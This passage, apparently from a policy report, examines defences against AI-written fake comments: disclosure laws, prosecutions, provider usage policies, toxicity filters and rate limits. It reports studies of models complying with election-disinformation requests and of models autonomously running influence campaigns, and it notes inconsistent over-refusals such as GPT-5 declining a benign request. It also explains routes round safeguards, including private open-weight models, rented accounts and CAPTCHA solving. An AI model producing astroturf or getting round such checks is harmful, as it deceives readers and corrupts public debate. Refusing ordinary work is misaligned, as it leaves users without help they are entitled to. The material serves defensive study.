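The law is too narrow to cover most of the campaigns described so far. It probably doesn't cover a comment that attacks a policy when no election is at stake. It defines a bot as an automated account that makes all or nearly all of its posts without a person, so somebody who pastes in machine-written comments by hand probably isn't using one. It also covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, which excludes most local newspapers. In more than seven years, it has led to no well-known case against fake comments.

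A later California law applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users, which is very close to Wang and colleagues' wording. But it requires them to mark pictures, video and sound, not text.

Free speech protections explain much of this caution. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects anonymous political writing, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1995 in a case about unsigned leaflets. It also limits the government's power to punish lies or to force speakers to disclose information about themselves. An early draft of the bot law would have made platforms investigate reports of undisclosed bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could use such reports to silence or unmask human speakers, and legislators removed the requirement. In 2025 a federal judge struck down on free speech grounds a California law against deceptive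 AI-generated election content.

American authorities have a stronger legal position when they punish a deception that is already illegal, such as signing a real person's name without permission. But this doesn't help against comments signed with invented names.

### Why honest services comply and operators do not

A well-known AI company has good reasons to label its output. It has an address, assets and customers, so a regulator can easily find and fine it. Labelling also does the company little harm, because most chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the text. By the end of July 2026, around 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

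The operator of a fake-comment campaign has the opposite incentives. A comment that carries the label "written by AI for a marketing agency" is no use as evidence of public opinion. If the operator cares only about money, it will obey a disclosure rule when

p · F > B

where p is the chance that the authorities identify it and make it pay, F is the fine, and B is how much more the campaign is worth without labels. Suppose that B is €50,000 and F is €1 million. The operator then has a reason to comply only if p is above 5%. For an anonymous firm in another country, p is probably close to zero, and raising the fine won't change much.

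Compulsory disclosure is still useful. It stops legitimate companies from filling empty comment sections with unlabelled machine text, which the first DeepCom paper presented as a benefit. It gives prosecutors a simple offence to charge if they catch an operator. And if providers mark their text in a way that survives copying, publishers may be able to spot comments from operators who took no precautions. But readers who get used to seeing labels may assume that every unlabelled comment comes from a person.

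### Punishment after the fact

Courts and prosecutors have dealt with several large comment campaigns, but rarely quickly. South Korea's Druking affair became public in April 2018, almost a year after the presidential election in which the group had supported Moon Jae-in. A court convicted Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor, in January 2019. The Supreme Court upheld Druking's three-year sentence in February 2020 and Kim's two-year sentence in July 2021. Kim lost his office, but by then Moon had served more than four years of his five-year term.

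The Federal Communications Commission repealed the US net neutrality rules in December 2017, after a public consultation that year. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, did not report on fake comments in the consultation until May 2021, more than three years after the repeal. She found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million of them, supporting repeal. One college student had used software and invented names to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality.

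Three marketing companies that had supplied comments for the industry's campaign agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more paid $615,000 in May 2023. They were supposed to find people willing to sign comments, but fabricated their consent. The penalties come to roughly 60 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments. The broadband companies that had funded the campaign paid no penalty, because James did not find that they had broken New York law. An organisation that buys comments through a chain of contractors may therefore run little risk of a penalty if it doesn't look closely at how they get the comments.

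The Shanxi case was much faster. Xiaomi complained in April 2026, and prosecutors had charged the three suspects by 21 August. The suspects lived in the same country as the police, had verified identities and had received payments that investigators could trace.

Prosecutors have little hope of convicting the people responsible when a foreign state is behind the manipulation. In February 2018 the United States charged 13 Russians and three companies over online manipulation during the 2016 election, including Yevgeny Prigozhin and the troll farm he financed. None of the 13 came to court, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the case against the one company that had sent lawyers.

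Late punishment can still deter domestic firms and politicians with something to lose, and the investigations revealed how the campaigns worked. But it can't correct what readers believed at the time or rerun a consultation that ended years earlier.

### Governments that run campaigns themselves

A more basic objection to monitoring is that governments also fake public opinion. South Korea's intelligence service did so during the 2012 presidential election, which Park Geun-hye won. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) includes an account by an activist who was targeted with pornographic deepfakes. She attributes them to Spamouflage, a covert influence network that the report links to China's public security system. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi that OpenAI discovered also involved a user connected to Chinese law enforcement. China, which has the strictest comment rules,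 therefore also appears to be one of the largest operators of influence campaigns, and its regulator is unlikely to investigate its police.

Governments can also use monitoring against their critics. China's comment rules require sites to remove "negative" as well as illegal information, and tell users to promote "core socialist values". Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that the rules require platforms to train censors and approve all news-related comments in advance. Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom, interpreted the 2017 version as requiring sites to report offending commenters to the police. The 2022 rules require sites to report illegal and negative information to the internet regulator instead. This change may not reassure many commenters, since the regulator runs its campaigns jointly with the police ministry and sites know commenters'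 real names.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that independent prosecutors and courts can restrain a government that cheats, and South Korea offers some support for this. Prosecutors raided the intelligence service in April 2013, while Park was in office, and charged its former director, Won Sei-hoon, that June. But the lead prosecutor accused Park's justice minister of interfering. A court sentenced Won to three years in prison in February 2015, a higher court overturned the conviction, and a retrial in 2017 ended in a four-year sentence. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence in April 2018, more than five years after the election. The intelligence service admitted its role only in August 2017, after Park had lost power. The courts did punish Won, but the change of government probably helped.

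Regulators can police behaviour without judging opinions. A rule against running two hundred accounts as if they were two hundred people applies equally to supporters and opponents of the government. New York fined companies for fabricating consent, regardless of their position on net neutrality. A law against such behaviour is much better than a ban on "misleading" opinion, which gives officials room to decide what the public should think. However, a government can still abuse it by choosing whose accounts to investigate. Real activists who copy the same slogan, as many of Reza Pahlavi's supporters did, would be an easy target.

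Regulators can also collect less data. The European Commission's guidelines state that the marks in AI-generated text should reveal that a machine produced it, but not who requested it. Publishers can use such a mark to label a comment, and it doesn't help the police find a critic. The drawback is that it also doesn't help an honest investigator find whoever runs a manipulation campaign.

A government that does no monitoring leaves the decisions to companies like OpenAI and Meta, which answer to their owners and can change their policies at any time. A reasonable compromise is to let providers and publishers keep their own logs for a limited time, and to require investigators to get a court order for the records of particular accounts once there is evidence of coordination. Investigators would often get the records only after the comments had influenced readers, but no official would have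 a standing list of who had used a chatbot to criticise the government.

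## Excluding political topics and filtering sensitive comments

A company that offers a comment generator can restrict what the program writes without waiting for a regulator. Wang and colleagues suggested keeping such programs out of politics and filtering out "some sensitive comments". The generator excludes politics by writing nothing when it is given a political article. Another program does the filtering by checking each finished comment before the customer receives it. Publishers can also use both controls.

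| Who applies it | Excluding a topic | Filtering comments |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the generator | Refuses a political article before writing anything | Checks each comment before delivering it |
| Publisher | Closes comments under a political article | Checks each comment before or after it appears |

All of these controls depend on what a text is about or how it sounds, but a sincere comment and a fake one can have exactly the same wording.

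### Keeping a comment generator out of politics

One way to exclude politics is to leave political articles out of the training data. For a program like the one from 2021, which was trained only on news articles and readers' comments on them, this would probably make its political comments worse, but it wouldn't make the program refuse to write them. Given an article about a minister's speech, the program would still choose one of its topics and write a comment. Under the article about the actress's dress, one topic produced "It is nice", which would fit the minister's speech equally well. An operator who only wants the speech to look popular could use such a comment.

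The method is even less suitable for a general language model, whose training text includes history, law, economics and fiction, all of which involve politics. A model with no knowledge of politics couldn't summarise a newspaper, and few customers would want it.

The provider could instead use a classifier to estimate the probability that each article is political, and refuse to generate comments on any article above a chosen threshold. This should work well for an election report, but many articles are harder to classify.

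Suppose a newspaper runs a story in its business section about petrol prices rising by a tenth in a month. The story quotes an oil analyst, a motoring group and, in the last paragraph, a minister who defends the fuel tax. If "political" means whatever the newspaper puts in its politics section, the story isn't political. If it means any article that quotes a politician, the story is political, but so is a match report that quotes the president congratulating the team. If it means any subject that government policy affects, the provider would also have to refuse articles about schools, housing, farming and most other news.

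Comments add to the difficulty because they can be politically damaging without being obviously political. A check on the finished comments might catch "This is what you get for voting for them," but it is less likely to catch "I now spend £90 a week just driving to work." An operator who posted two hundred versions of the second comment under invented names could damage the government at least as much as the first would.

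Lowering the threshold would block more political articles, but also more harmless ones. An operator can still pick articles that get through, and the comments don't have to match the article. For example, the people behind "Trolling Stone" posted their complaints about an arrest under a magazine's posts about music.

### Providers' rules on political use

The large providers of language models mostly exclude political uses through their terms of service. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to the 2021 proposal by banning all lobbying and campaign content, but dropped the blanket ban in September 2025. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had reported that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The company kept its restrictions on uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. This is evidence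 that a broad exclusion hinders legitimate work, though a company with paying customers also has a commercial reason to relax one.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids customers to create fake personas or accounts that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", giving sock puppets and astroturfing as examples. It also forbids building tools for such campaigns or selling them as a service. Inventing the two hundred commuters would break these rules whether or not petrol prices count as political.

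OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* starts with a narrower subject, political campaigning, which it defines as large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including implied support or opposition. Comments that blame the governing party for petrol prices would probably qualify, but comments that only ask for a lower fuel tax might not, unless the tax was on the ballot. OpenAI could probably act against the campaign anyway, because it also prohibits lobbying and lists "fake comments" and other astroturfing among its examples of banned uses. The ban on mass campaign messages applies even if a person reviews each message before sending it.

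Google does not ban campaigning as such, but its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misleading claims about democratic processes that are intended to deceive. It also forbids users to deceive people by claiming that generated content is solely a human's work. The second rule arguably covers any machine-written comment signed with an invented person's name.

Anthropic's wording suits astroturfing best because it forbids the deception directly, so nobody has to decide what counts as political. Any of these rules is hard to enforce, since customers seldom say what they will do with the text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) classes a request for talking points for a speech supporting a political policy as a borderline case of political campaigning, because someone might give such a speech without belonging to a campaign. Under OpenAI's rules, a person may get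 help with talking points they will deliver themselves, but may not turn the same sentences into fifty fake comments.

A provider can learn more from the pattern of requests than from any single request. Someone who asks for ten opinions on petrol prices could be preparing for a school debate, but an innocent purpose is much less likely if they ask for hundreds every day, each from a different invented speaker.

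Models also don't always behave as their makers have announced. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when asked explicitly. But *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that several language models, when pressed for voting advice, usually recommended a party or candidate. Giving voting advice to someone who asks is much less harmful than writing fake comments, but the result is a reason to test models rather than rely on policy documents.

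### Whether models refuse to write election propaganda

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested this in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024). They wrote DisElect, a collection of 2,200 requests that an operator might make before a British election. Half the requests involved false information about voting, such as a claim that library cards were valid voter identification. The other half involved invented stories about 50 members of parliament (MPs), such as an accusation of misusing campaign funds.

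The researchers asked each model for text that followed the stages of a campaign: the start of a news article, a profile for a social media account, a post complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with such a post. Of these, the replies are closest to fake comments. For comparison, the researchers also added 50 honest questions about elections.

The researchers put the requests to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Another language model sorted the answers into four groups: open refusals, "soft" refusals that avoided the task without saying so, incoherent answers, and answers that fulfilled the request. In a sample of 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the sorting model had identified open refusals with 96% accuracy.

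Across all models, only 6.8% of the answers about voting and 12.4% of those about MPs were open refusals. Just three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than a tenth of the requests in any part of the test. Soft refusals were more common, at 21.4% for voting and 17.5% for MPs. But the five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent answers, so many of these probably reflect a lack of ability rather than caution.

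Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the honest questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused some of the malicious requests but none of the honest questions, so a model can have safeguards and still answer ordinary voters.

All three cautious models were much more likely to refuse when the request specified a right-wing speaker than a left-wing one. They also protected some politicians better than others, refusing most often for female Labour MPs and least often for male Conservatives. A provider that adopts such a safeguard to keep elections fair may therefore help one side more than the other. The models often differed in what else they refused, so an operator refused by one model might have succeeded with another.

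DisElect probably overstates how well refusals would have stopped a determined operator, because Williams and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of request and made no attempt to get around a refusal. But some of the requests look quite harmless, such as one for a complaint that an MP had approved a new nuclear power station. The researchers don't claim that a model should refuse every request in the collection, so a low refusal rate isn't simply a failure.

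More recent results vary widely. In Olejnik's 2025 test of small models, none of the 11,520 political replies was a refusal. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its own models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 declined every harmful request and helped with every legitimate one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of the requests.

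The models did somewhat worse when Anthropic simulated longer conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The company also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign by themselves. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction.

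These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Anthropic chose different requests and was testing its own products. They suggest that refusals have improved a good deal, at least for recognisably harmful requests. A request for a tired commuter's remark about petrol isn't recognisably harmful, so even a perfect score on the 300 harmful requests wouldn't show how a model would treat it. ChatGPT wrote the comments for "High Five" in large batches. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately can choose one that doesn't refuse.

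Williams and colleagues doubt that safeguards within the model can fully prevent such campaigns. They think it may be better to look for patterns of misuse, which both AI providers and social media platforms already do.

Refusals also inconvenience people unconnected to any campaign. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 refused a request involving the Wikipedia page for "Tech bro", which has a section on political influence and support for Trump. The stated reason was unverifiable claims about real people or events. The researchers found such refusals inconsistent, so users could not easily predict which political subjects the model would refuse.

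### Closing comments under political articles

A publisher can exclude politics more reliably than an AI provider can, because the publisher controls the page. If an article has no comment section, nobody can post a fake comment there, whether a person or a program wrote it.

The Guardian adopted a policy of this kind in January 2016. According to Stephen Pritchard, the readers' editor of its sister paper, the Observer, it decided not to open comments on articles about race, immigration and Islam unless its moderators could handle the discussion and thought it could be constructive. The Guardian was responding to abuse rather than astroturfing, as its staff thought these subjects attracted too many toxic comments.

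Less than five months later, Britain voted to leave the European Union after a campaign in which immigration was a central issue. Where comments stayed closed, readers couldn't point out a mistake below the article, describe their own experience, or see that other readers disagreed with the author. They could still argue on social media, but newspapers have less control over who takes part there, and fake accounts are a well-documented problem.

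Closing a comment section also removes far more than the fake comments. Under the ABS-CBN post that "High Five" targeted, perhaps 2% of the comments were fake, so closing the section would have removed about 49 other comments for each fake one. Under the ZDFheute post about Iran, where copies of one text made up 37% of the comments, it would have removed fewer than two other comments for each copy. Closure is therefore a reasonable emergency measure under a single post that a campaign has overrun, but a poor general policy for political news.

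### What toxicity filters look for

Most filters in comment sections are designed to detect abuse. The best known is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and has offered for free. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 research papers that used or studied it.

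Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. To build the classifier, people labelled large numbers of comments, and the program learned which wording went with which label. It gives each new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, attacks on someone's identity and severe toxicity. A publisher chooses a threshold t and holds back every comment whose score is at least t.

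A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a comment is twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4, or that 80% of readers would object to it. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and very few comment sections have such a high share.

A filter's flags are less reliable when toxic comments are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test collection with 5,000 comments of each kind, it flags 4,500 toxic comments and 250 harmless ones, so about 95% of what it flags is toxic. If a newspaper receives 10,000 comments, of which only 500 are toxic, the same filter flags 450 toxic comments and 475 harmless ones, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

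Perspective also scores each comment by itself, without taking into account who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. This is a drawback even for detecting insults, since friends can use a word that would be abusive from a stranger. It is a much bigger drawback for detecting astroturfing, where the main question is who wrote the comment.

### Why a polite fake comment passes

An operator could post this comment under the report on petrol prices: "I worked at a refinery for twenty years and prices always jump in autumn. The minister's tax cut is the only thing keeping them down." In this example, the commenter doesn't exist, there was no tax cut, and the operator has posted similar comments under thirty other names. But a toxicity filter is unlikely to block the comment, because it is polite, on topic and free of the insults, threats and profanity that the filter is designed to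 detect.

The European broadcasters' systems had already blocked some offensive comments before Wackenreuther and colleagues counted the rest, so the broadcasters' investigation shows what remains after ordinary moderation. The widely copied appeal for Iran described Iranians abroad as "deeply worried about the safety of our fellow citizens". A toxicity filter is unlikely to block such a sentence, and it shouldn't, because many of the people who posted it were probably real.

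The copied calls to violence on ZDFheute's page also got past moderation. Wackenreuther and colleagues don't explain why, and the blocked comments are missing from the data, so nobody can calculate what share of abuse the systems caught. But publishers evidently can't assume that a filter will remove even open incitement.

Filters have particular trouble with political rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2025 study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility. The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that Perspective found. At the best possible threshold, Perspective scored 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

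The maker of a comment generator can also control how the program writes, but switching off a topic may not prevent offensive comments. The 2021 program's makers could have switched off the topic that contained strong reactions such as "disgusting". Under the article about the actress, however, this topic produced "So cute", while the more offensive "Gain weight" came from the topic about food.

A better filter in the generator could even help an operator. Publishers and platforms remove abusive comments and sometimes suspend the accounts that post them, so an operator whose generator filters out abuse gets comments that are more likely to stay online. The filter would still be useful in a chatbot, where the aim is to avoid insulting the user, but it does very little against political manipulation.

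### What is replacing Perspective

Many publishers will soon have to change their filters. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it won't directly help users move to another one.

Hartmann and colleagues examine several replacements for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so its definition of toxicity is much the same. It supports seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its makers warn that it may rate swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name.

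Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without clearly announcing it. When researchers rescored one large collection of texts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A newspaper that kept the same threshold through such a change could have started publishing many comments it would previously have held back, without knowing why.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight models, check each comment against the publisher's own written description of what to block. General language models can do the same. On Discourse's *Google Perspective API* page, staff of the forum-software company recommend its AI plugin, which uses such models, as a cheaper and more flexible replacement.

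These newer filters could be more useful against fake comments. For example, a publisher could have the model compare a comment with the article and flag the claim about the minister's tax cut because the article doesn't mention one. But commenters often add facts that an article leaves out, and these comments are some of the most valuable. The model also can't determine from the text whether the writer ever worked at a refinery. A publisher that can block anything it describes could just as easily block opinions it dislikes, so readers would have good reason to ask for the description.

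### Whose comments get blocked

Filters make different mistakes about different groups. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, posts about LGBTQ people, and slurs reclaimed by the groups they once insulted. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" received a high toxicity score just because it named an identity. Perspective also misses a good deal of hatred against minorities, especially when the writer only implies it, and it can mistake a reply condemning hatred for hatred.

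Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. An international broadcaster that used one threshold for every language would therefore be much stricter with some readers than with others.

Researchers can measure these differences but can't fully explain them, because Jigsaw didn't publish enough about the people who labelled the training comments or the instructions they followed. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw was still more open than most of its competitors. It published its own evaluations of bias, so Perspective's faults are unusually well documented, and closed competitors could be worse.

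The same errors can also affect language models. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. This removed a disproportionate amount of text by the groups whose writing it over-flagged, which left the models worse at understanding those groups. Removing political text with an equally imperfect classifier could have similar side effects.

Filtering may also distort the balance of opinion under an article, because the people whom a policy hurts are often angrier than those who support it. Suppose a proposed fuel tax attracts 100 real comments, half for and half against. If a filter removes 20 heated comments from opponents and five from supporters, 45 remain in favour and 30 against, so support appears to be 60% instead of 50%. If an operator then adds 25 polite fake comments in favour, apparent support rises to 70%. Without the filter, the same 25 fakes would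 have raised it to only 60%.

These figures are invented, and in another debate the supporters might be the angry ones. But a campaign that can write politely on demand has an advantage over real people who can't always stay polite, and a stricter filter increases that advantage.

A publisher can limit the damage by sending flagged comments to a moderator instead of deleting them automatically. With the filter described earlier, a moderator would have to read 925 flagged comments out of every 10,000, which is feasible for a large newspaper but difficult for a local one. Publishers also have a commercial reason not to filter too strictly. In an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on them and the number of advertisements they saw.

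## Limiting how many comments can be submitted

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, a person or a program can take in a given time. It applies regardless of a comment's topic or politeness, so it can stop fakes that a filter would let through. The fourth safeguard proposed in 2021 was a rate limit on requests to the comment generator. Websites can set other limits, and an operator would have to obtain something different to get around each one.

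| What the limit counts | Who can set it | What an operator needs to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the generator | The provider of a hosted model | More customer accounts, or an open-weight model on a private computer |
| Comments per account | The site where the comments appear | More accounts |
| Comments per person across many sites | A group of sites that share an identity check | More people's identities |
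| Comments per article in a short time | The site where the comments appear | Patience, or more articles |

A newspaper controls these limits only on its own website. It largely depends on Meta's limits for comments under its Facebook and Instagram posts.

Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when somebody gains undue influence in a system by controlling many identities that it counts as separate people. Most ways of getting round a comment limit are Sybil attacks, so how well the limit works depends largely on how expensive it is to get an extra identity.

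### Requests to the generator

A provider can easily count requests, but one request can produce a large batch of comments, as in the "High Five" campaign. With a limit of 100 requests a day, an operator who asked for 50 comments each time could get 5,000 comments a day.

The provider could limit the number of words instead, but ten thousand comments of ten words each add up to only 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. A company that uses a language model to answer its customers' emails may need more than that every day, so a limit tight enough to stop the operator would also stop the company.

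A low limit still makes sense for new or free accounts, because the operator then has to open more accounts, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice the campaign.

### Comments per account

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), opened in January 2026 without rate limits. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the total. They posted at least 118,199 of these on 5 February.

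A cap of 20 comments a day per account would have cut the four accounts' combined output on 5 February to 80. A search for copied text might have missed these accounts because their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, but the cap would still have worked.

The operator would have needed 5,910 accounts to post 118,199 comments under such a cap. That would hardly have been an obstacle on Moltbook, where anyone could register more agents with a simple program. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, controlled by only about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Another 174,282 comments had no author name, so a per-account cap could not have applied to them.

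The four accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5%. Li attributes this to action by the platform but does not describe the action. Other accounts partly replaced the four, and one of them posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

Most websites make new accounts somewhat harder to get, often by sending a code to a mobile phone. Sellers get round this by renting out phone numbers long enough to receive the code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks their prices for hundreds of platforms. In the year to July 2025 the average price was $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers linked the high prices to expensive SIM cards and stricter identity checks on buyers. A country's telephone rules may therefore protect a comment section more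 than the newspaper's own sign-up page does.

Websites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights. CAPTCHAs no longer distinguish people from programs well. In 2023 a team led by the University of California, Irvine, found that programs built to solve them were usually faster and more accurate than people. A year later, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved every image puzzle they gave it from Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2. AI has become much better at using websites since then.

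An operator without a program that solves CAPTCHAs can pay people to solve them, typically for a few dollars per thousand. Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve wouldn't stop one person from running two hundred accounts, because it would only show that a human had solved it.

### Naver's limits

Naver, the South Korean portal at the centre of the Druking affair, has allowed each user three comments per article and 50 votes a day since April 2018, according to Kang's *Naver Strengthens Comment Policy Ahead of Presidential Election*. Users must also wait 60 seconds between comments and 10 seconds between votes. At first, they could delete a comment and post another, but since October 2021 deleted comments have counted towards the limit.

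Naver added a limit of ten replies per person in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver "Immediate Deletion of Election Law Violation Comments"*. The three-comment limit was still in force in March 2026, and only accounts that had passed an identity check could comment, according to Design Compass' *Naver suspends comments on political articles during election season* (2026).

The limits of 2018 were easy to evade. HanCinema's *Korean Portals Drag Heels Over Online Opinion-Rigging* reports that a month after they took effect, anyone could rent a Naver account for 900 won for a day, or about 30,000 won ($28) for up to a month. It also reports that Druking's group cast 2.1 million votes on Naver in January 2018. At 50 votes per account per day, casting that many in a month would take 1,355 accounts, which would cost about $38,000 to rent. That might be expensive for a blogger and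 his friends, but a well-funded national campaign could afford it.

The limit of three comments per article is less effective. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2026) examined 260 million comments under Naver's most-read articles from 2008 to 2020 and found an average of 324 per article. An operator with 108 accounts could post another 324 within the limit, and so write half the comments. At the 2018 price, renting these accounts for a day would cost about $90, and the operator could use them again under the next article.

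Such a limit may barely affect long-running propaganda accounts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Information Attacks*, studied 70 Naver accounts that a South Korean security institute had identified as working for foreign interests. Together, the accounts left 356,378 comments on 262,875 articles, or about 1.4 per article. The average account posted 5,091 comments. Even if it had posted them all within one year, it would have averaged 14 a day, so a daily limit of 20 would have had little effect. However, some accounts must have had much busier days than the average, and Naver's own limit may have held down the later figures.

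No published study seems to have measured what Naver's caps achieved by themselves. Kim and colleagues also used a computer model to flag 23,998 more suspected accounts, and found that the suspects' propaganda comments peaked in 2018, the year the limits began. The timing suggests the limits may have helped, but the researchers were not testing them. They point out that the earlier rise coincided with a diplomatic conflict over an American missile defence system, so the later fall may partly reflect the end of that conflict.

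In 2018, Naver also began showing the newest comments first instead of those with the most reactions, a change examined in *Does rule change cause activity change?* (2020). The new order made vote-rigging less worthwhile, with or without a cap on votes. Naver evidently still saw a problem in April 2025, when it began alerting publishers if a comment suddenly gained a great many votes (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver to Implement Measures Against News Comment Manipulation from April 29*).

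### One limit for each person

Account limits fail when one person can have many accounts. Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues (2020), in *TrollThrottle*, designed a system that counts people instead, without telling a newspaper who they are. Each person gets a fixed number of numbered slots per day and can use each slot once, on any participating site and under any nickname. It works like this:

1. A reader proves to a "verifier" that she is a real person who hasn't registered before. The verifier could be a company that checks identities for banks, a newspaper that knows its paying subscribers, or a service that reads the chip in her passport.
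2. A separate organisation, the "issuer", gives her an anonymous credential. This is a digital proof of membership that works with a secret key, which the issuer never sees.
3. When she writes a comment, her software signs it for one slot, such as slot 7 on 5 December. The signature proves that a registered person wrote the comment but doesn't reveal which one. It also contains a code for that slot.
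4. The software sends the signature to a public ledger, a shared record that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It sends the comment itself to the newspaper.
5. The newspaper checks that the signature is valid, that the slot number is within the daily limit, and that the code appears only once on the ledger. It then publishes the comment, unless the comment breaks moderation rules that all the sites have agreed on.

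The system depends on how the software calculates the code:

code = h(t, i)^k

Here t is the date, i is the slot number, and k is the reader's secret key. The function h turns the date and slot number into an element of a mathematical group. A computer can easily raise that element to the power k, but working back from the result to k is extremely hard.

If the reader uses slot 7 twice on the same day, the two codes match, even if she posts on different sites under different names, so the second site rejects the comment. Slot 8 produces a different code, and nobody without her key can tell that both codes came from the same person. Newspapers that pooled their records therefore couldn't use the codes to collect everything she had written.

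The ledger also gives the commenter some protection against censorship. If a newspaper refuses a comment that follows the rules, she can publish the comment and its signature to prove that she submitted it, without giving her name.

Esiyok and colleagues tested the system on their own Reddit forum and simulated the traffic of larger sites. A national newspaper with 168,000 comments a day would need one processor core to check the signatures, which would cost $1.20 a day at $0.05 an hour. An international newspaper with 268,000 comments would pay the same, and all of Reddit, with 4.9 million, would pay $3.60. These figures cover only the computing. The websites would also pay the issuer a fee, and somebody would have to pay for the identity checks, which would probably cost far more than the computing.

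### What the limit costs an operator

If the daily limit is τ, an operator who wants to post n comments in one day needs

⌈n/τ⌉

identities, where the brackets mean that the result is rounded up. With a limit of 20, posting 10,000 comments takes 10,000/20 = 500 identities.

A patient operator needs far fewer identities, because the limit resets every day. Over 30 days, one identity can post 600 comments, so 17 identities are enough for 10,000. Esiyok and colleagues consider adding limits of 100 comments a week and 300 a month, which would double the number of identities needed to 34. The extra limits would have affected only 443 more Reddit users in June 2019, on top of the 206,855 who exceeded the daily limit, so they would add very little burden for honest users.

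The price of 500 identities depends mainly on how strictly they are checked. The table uses the prices given so far. It also uses the 20 to 50 yuan that the Shanxi group paid for many of its Chinese real-name accounts, and a laboratory study, cited by Esiyok and colleagues, of what people would accept for their Facebook accounts.

| Type of account | Price of one | Price of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| New account with a British phone number, 2025 | $0.10 | $50 |
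| New account with an American phone number, 2025 | $0.26 | $130 |
| Naver account for one day, 2018 | $0.83 | About $420 |
| New account with a Japanese phone number, 2025 | $4.93 | About $2,470 |
| Chinese account with a verified real name, 2026 | $3 to $7 | $1,500 to $3,500 |
| Facebook account sold by its real owner | $26 | $13,000 |

A language model can write 10,000 comments for around $15, so in every row the identities would cost more than the text. The limit therefore replaces some of the expense that language models removed by making human writers unnecessary. But $13,000 is still a small sum for a government or an industry lobby.

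Esiyok and colleagues make a similar estimate for a much bigger operation. Bots posted about 3.4 million election-related tweets in the week before the 2016 US presidential election. With a limit of 20 tweets a day per identity, the same campaign would have needed about 24,000 stolen or purchased identities, costing roughly $630,000 at $26 each. That is about half of the $1.25 million they give as the pre-election budget of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. TrollThrottle would have made such a campaign much more expensive but not impossible.

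Nobody knows what a TrollThrottle credential would sell for. Someone who sells a Facebook account may lose photographs and friends, but most people who read the news never comment, so they would give up nothing they use by lending their comment slots. A political party or an employer might persuade people to lend their slots for free. But an operator who recruits 500 people risks one of them talking to a journalist.

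A dishonest verifier could also invent people. To discourage this, the issuer audits a random share of the identity checks. If it audits a share a, a verifier that invents m people escapes every audit with a probability of

(1 − a)^m

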